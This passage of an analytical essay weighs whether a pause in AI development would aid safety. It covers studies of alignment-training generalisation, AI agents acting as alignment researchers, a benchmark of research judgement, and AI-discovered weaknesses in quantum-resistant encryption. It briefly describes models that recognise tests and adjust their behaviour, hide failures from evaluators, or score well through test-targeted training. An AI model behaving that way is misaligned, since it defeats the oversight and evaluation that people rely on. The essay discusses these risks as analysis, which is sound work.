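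The same researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its test score improved, but it did no better in separate audits. A developer that used a delay for this kind of training would have better results to show but little extra safety. Whether OpenAI avoided this with GPT-6.2 Astra matters more than how many weeks the delay lasted.

The near-zero result came from only one test, on models that were older and less capable than the ones people worry about. It shows that good alignment training can affect more than the behaviour it directly targets, but not that the effect would survive in a model that could recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

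Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, gives a more pessimistic account. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to the team, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is summarising experience rather than reporting an experiment, so he gives no error rate or sample size. But his team is well placed to know, and a company has little to gain from admitting this problem.

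The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found one method that carried over and another that didn't, and Lindsey may be describing how often developers get the second result. If so, extra time would be valuable for working out which methods carry over, but much less valuable for giving models more of the training that doesn't.

### What automated researchers can do

A short delay would achieve more if AI could do much of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), in small, openly available models. They reduced all ten, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

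This is good evidence that AI can speed up part of safety research. But people had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so an agent could try an idea, look at the score and try again. That method doesn't work for failures no one has noticed, or when a model hides its failures from whoever is measuring them.

Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI seems much worse at that. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models had to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

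Newer models did no better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored close to chance and Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below half could be bad luck, but the newer models should have done noticeably better if judgement about research improved along with other abilities. The test is limited as a measure of good judgement because the experts' labels are opinions about which proposal is better, and nobody has carried out all the proposed research to check them.

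Automated researchers could therefore spend a pause doing a great deal of competent work on the wrong problems. People would have to choose the problems, and the number of people available to do so doesn't double every few months. This complicates the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which relies on AI for most of its alignment research, though a decade would leave more time than six weeks to find out whether the automated researchers' judgement had improved.

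It also suggests a change to Gan's model, in which safety research reduces all later danger at the same rate. Suppose that half of the danger comes from failures that researchers can't yet measure, and that their work doesn't reduce that half. A year's pause that would otherwise reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40% would reduce it only to about 62%. Learning to detect the hidden failures would be worth more than further progress on the ones researchers can already measure.

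### Encryption and the lead that defenders have

Outsiders can see more of this process in encryption, because they can check published attacks and track when people replace a vulnerable system. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break much of the encryption now in use, so governments and companies have begun to switch to systems meant to resist one. In 2026, AI found weaknesses in both kinds of system.

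In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

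They could respond in a day because nobody had started using HAWK. Faster AI progress helped defenders in this case. If AI able to find the flaw had arrived several years later, HAWK might already have been protecting banks and software updates, and its users would have had to replace it before attackers found the same flaw.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four more papers, on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the main quantum-resistant systems. One presented a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three gave evidence that some lattice systems are secure. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) that the attack doesn't break the current US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep switching to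 quantum-resistant encryption, so they have to make the change while AI is still being used to test whether the new encryption is sound.

The situation is worse for encryption that people already depend on. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that AI companies' unpublished discoveries about such encryption led US officials to urge a faster switch, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Unlike HAWK, this encryption can take years to replace, because organisations have to find every place they use it and then update equipment, software and contracts. Attackers can also copy encrypted messages today and read them once a method becomes available, so some of the time for protecting secrets that must last for decades has already passed.

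Defenders have only until someone else makes the same discoveries. Ortutay reports Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If any model of similar ability can find these weaknesses, secrecy may give defenders less than a year, but replacing old encryption takes several years. A slowdown in AI that every country joined would help a great deal in this case, because people could keep replacing the encryption during the slowdown.

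A slowdown in cryptography research by two American companies would help less. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the US National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause and then leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced no pause, but they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

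OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives people who protect computer systems a real but possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI wants governments to use this time to give defenders advanced AI and to fix old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. For encryption, the advantage ends when an attacker finds one of the unpublished weaknesses, and that attacker has good reason to keep the discovery secret.
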